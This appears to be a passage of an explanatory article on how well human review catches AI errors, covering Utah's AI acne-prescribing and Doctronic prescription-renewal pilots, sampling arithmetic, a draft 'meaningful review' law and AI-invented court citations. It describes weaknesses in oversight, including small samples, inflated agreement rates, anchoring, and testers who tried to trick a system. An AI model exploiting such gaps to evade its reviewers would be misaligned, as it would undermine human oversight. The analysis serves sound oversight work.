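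The experts trusted the institution and wanted the tool built, but they tired of the repetitive tasks. They found it hard to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about how AI systems work, and some worried about their knowledge going into the training data. When the team ran short of expert examples, it expanded the data artificially. The team's evaluation ended up combining the experts' input, the developers' judgment and scores from an LLM judge.

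None of this was negligent, and the team was open about it with the researcher. But someone who heard only that "experts evaluated the chatbot" would not know how much of the judging was done by developers and a program. The researcher observed the work directly rather than relying on recollection, but covered only one small team and a subject where mistakes are rarely dangerous.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

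Utah has put its review rules in writing. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let an app from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. The patient fills in a medical history and scans their face, and the software scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review:

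1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample of at least 10%.

Accounts differ on the details. HealthDay reports that the sample checks are monthly, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that they are weekly. A summary of the agreement by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), says that two physicians review each prescription in the first stage.

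To move to the next stage, the app must match the reviewing physician's decision at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't have the drug at all. The first condition is a reasonable filter, because if physicians would reject 10% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, it has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 cases.

The second condition is stricter but harder to test, because patients with a hard stop may be rare. Suppose 2% of patients have one and the app misses a quarter of them. The chance that it misses none is 61% over the first 100 patients and about 8% over all 500. The second stage is therefore valuable even though its reviews come too late to help the patient concerned.

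A bigger weakness is that careless review also produces high agreement. A physician who approved every prescription unread would agree with the app 100% of the time, and a careful one may still be anchored by a prescription already on the screen. The agreement rate would be more convincing if physicians chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the app's choice, or if the state planted a few wrong prescriptions to see whether physicians stopped them.

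### What a sample can miss

In the third stage, with a 10% sample, no physician sees up to nine in ten wrong prescriptions. The checks can now only alert the company and the state to a problem with the app, and small samples are bad at that.

Suppose 2% of the app's decisions are wrong and a physician checks 20 of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no error is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. In general, if a share $e$ of decisions is wrong, the reviewer's catch rate is $c$ and the sample has $n$ decisions, the chance of finding nothing is

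$$(1 - ec)^n$$

The figures in this table are illustrative and don't come from the pilot. A year of monthly checks on 20 prescriptions would make 240.

| Chance of finding no error | 20 checked | 100 checked | 240 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, reviewer catches every error | 67% | 13% | 1% |
| 2% wrong, reviewer catches 60% | 79% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.5% wrong, reviewer catches every error | 90% | 61% | 30% |

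Reviewers can therefore learn very little from a month of checks that finds no errors. If they combine the results of a full year without errors, they can learn a good deal about common errors but much less about rare ones. A company could also change its software during the year, and the earlier checks would then apply only to the old version.

This may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, though the same sampling plan would be much harder to defend for blood thinners. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state also has other ways to learn of problems. The company must report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, and patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A physician chosen by the state's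 medical licensing board oversees the reviews, which should make them less dependent on the company.

### How an agreement rate of 91% became 97%

The acne pilot is only two months old, but Utah has results from an earlier one. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has processed requests to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months, when a physician still had to authorise every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

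A second physician then reviewed that 9%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because it did not include the 91% that the first physician had approved. If the second physician had reviewed those too and objected to one in twenty, both would have approved about 86% of all cases.

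The second physicians may well have been right that the extra tests were unnecessary. But the 97% measures how often at least one of two doctors was satisfied, not how often the AI was right. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The independent review that the state has started will be better evidence.

When the AI referred a case to a physician instead of recommending renewal, the physician considered the referral too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but it might also remove some referrals that mattered, so the 91% would need to be measured again. Utah's AI office says it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

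In April, the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, warning that renewals require clinical reassessment, but it did not report any injuries. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also noted that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. Because a physician authorised every request, the absence of serious incidents reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians. It doesn't show how the AI would perform once physicians no longer authorise every request.

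### A legal definition of review

On 24 November 2026, the same office published draft legislation that would define "meaningful review" of clinical AI. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reached them, and have the authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements would not count:

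- spot checks on some of the outputs
- review that happens once the patient already has the result
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- a default under which the AI's decision takes effect if no clinician objects
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case

By this definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot involves meaningful review, and only if the physicians have enough time. The draft wouldn't ban the later stages, since it lets systems act before review under a temporary state agreement like the one Nolla already has. The fifth exclusion is probably the most important for ordinary hospitals, where a clinician may formally approve every output but have no time to read it. It will also be the hardest to enforce, unless the state sets a limit on the number of outputs.

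Legal risk may also affect how reviewers judge AI output. In an experiment reported in Nonalgorithmic, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story had no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful flags, which would raise the false-alarm rate. In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI's flag, but 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. Participants were reacting to written stories, not deciding real cases, but the results suggest that an independent first reading might protect the doctor in court as well as limit anchoring.

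### Invented citations in court filings

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Lawyers have still repeatedly signed filings with citations invented by AI.

A May 2025 order by a court-appointed special master describes how faulty citations got into a brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute. Two law firms represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to the other firm, where lawyers worked it into the brief without knowing that AI had produced it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist.

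The special master had found the arguments interesting enough to look up the cases. He asked about two that he couldn't find, and the lawyers removed only those two and refiled the brief with other AI errors still in it. He later ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. The second firm added nothing as a reviewer, apparently because its lawyers assumed the checking was already done, rather than because they made the same errors of judgment as the first firm.

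The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025 and has grown since. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so they aren't failures of a lawyer's review. The total doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. A real case that the AI has misread will go undetected more often than a nonexistent case, which is unusually easy to expose because an opponent only has to search for it.

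The other cases have the same limitation. The Gemini guidance became public because someone showed it to a journalist, and raters with clear instructions and enough time have little reason to talk to one. Utah counts disagreements between physicians and the AI, which leaves out errors that both accept. These cases show that review can fail when raters are unqualified, samples are too small, or a colleague assumes someone else has checked. Measuring how often it fails would require rechecking a random sample of everything reviewers approved, using a better method.

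### What published studies leave out

Many research papers omit even basic figures of this kind. Mei and colleagues' review of 284 papers, described in the first section, found that fewer than a third explained how raters resolved disagreements. According to Spurthi Tallam in the Hindustan Times, the review also found that more than half did not report whether their raters agreed with one another.

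Without an agreement figure, readers can't tell whether three raters independently reached the same verdict or disagreed constantly and the researchers averaged their scores. A missing figure doesn't mean that the ratings were bad, since a study with one rater, for example, has no agreement to report.

All the papers came from computational linguistics, so medical or legal journals may do better or worse. Tallam argues that companies' claims of human review are probably even less transparent, since peer-reviewed research is already so incomplete. That is plausible, because a company can advertise "human-reviewed" answers without describing the reviewers, but Tallam infers it from academic papers rather than from evidence about companies.
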